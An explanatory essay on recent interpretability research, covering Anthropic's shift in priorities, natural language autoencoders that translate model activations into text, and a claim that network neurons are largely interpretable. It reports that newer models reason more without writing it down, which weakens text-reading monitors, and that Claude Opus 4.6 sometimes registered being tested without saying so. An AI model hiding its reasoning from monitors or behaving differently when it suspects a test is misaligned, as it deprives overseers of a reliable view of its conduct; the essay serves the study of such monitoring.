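Researchers who study large language models face the same choice between reading what a model writes and examining its internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2026, describes a change in its research team's priorities. For years, the team mainly sought a complete account of how neural networks work, built up from interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

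One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it.

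Engineers are finding it easier to translate a system's internal activity into ordinary language than to explain its whole mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method for doing this. A language model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The two models are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

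When the researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without writing so. They checked such findings with independent methods, which was sensible because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true. In principle, the two models could come to use "cyclist" to mean a pedestrian, and the reconstruction would be just as accurate.

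Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools of this general kind. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as they explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

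*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. It reports that in image models with a few ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers might be able to find a driving network's response to pedestrians without first training a sparse autoencoder, but they would still have to intervene on the network to learn whether the car's braking depends on that response.

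If a tool indicates that a car has registered a pedestrian on the right, engineers can check the recording, or put a dummy there and repeat the run. Nobody can check as directly whether a language model has registered that it is being tested. However, a car's network may store the same information in a different pattern after retraining, so carmakers would have to validate the tool again after each update.
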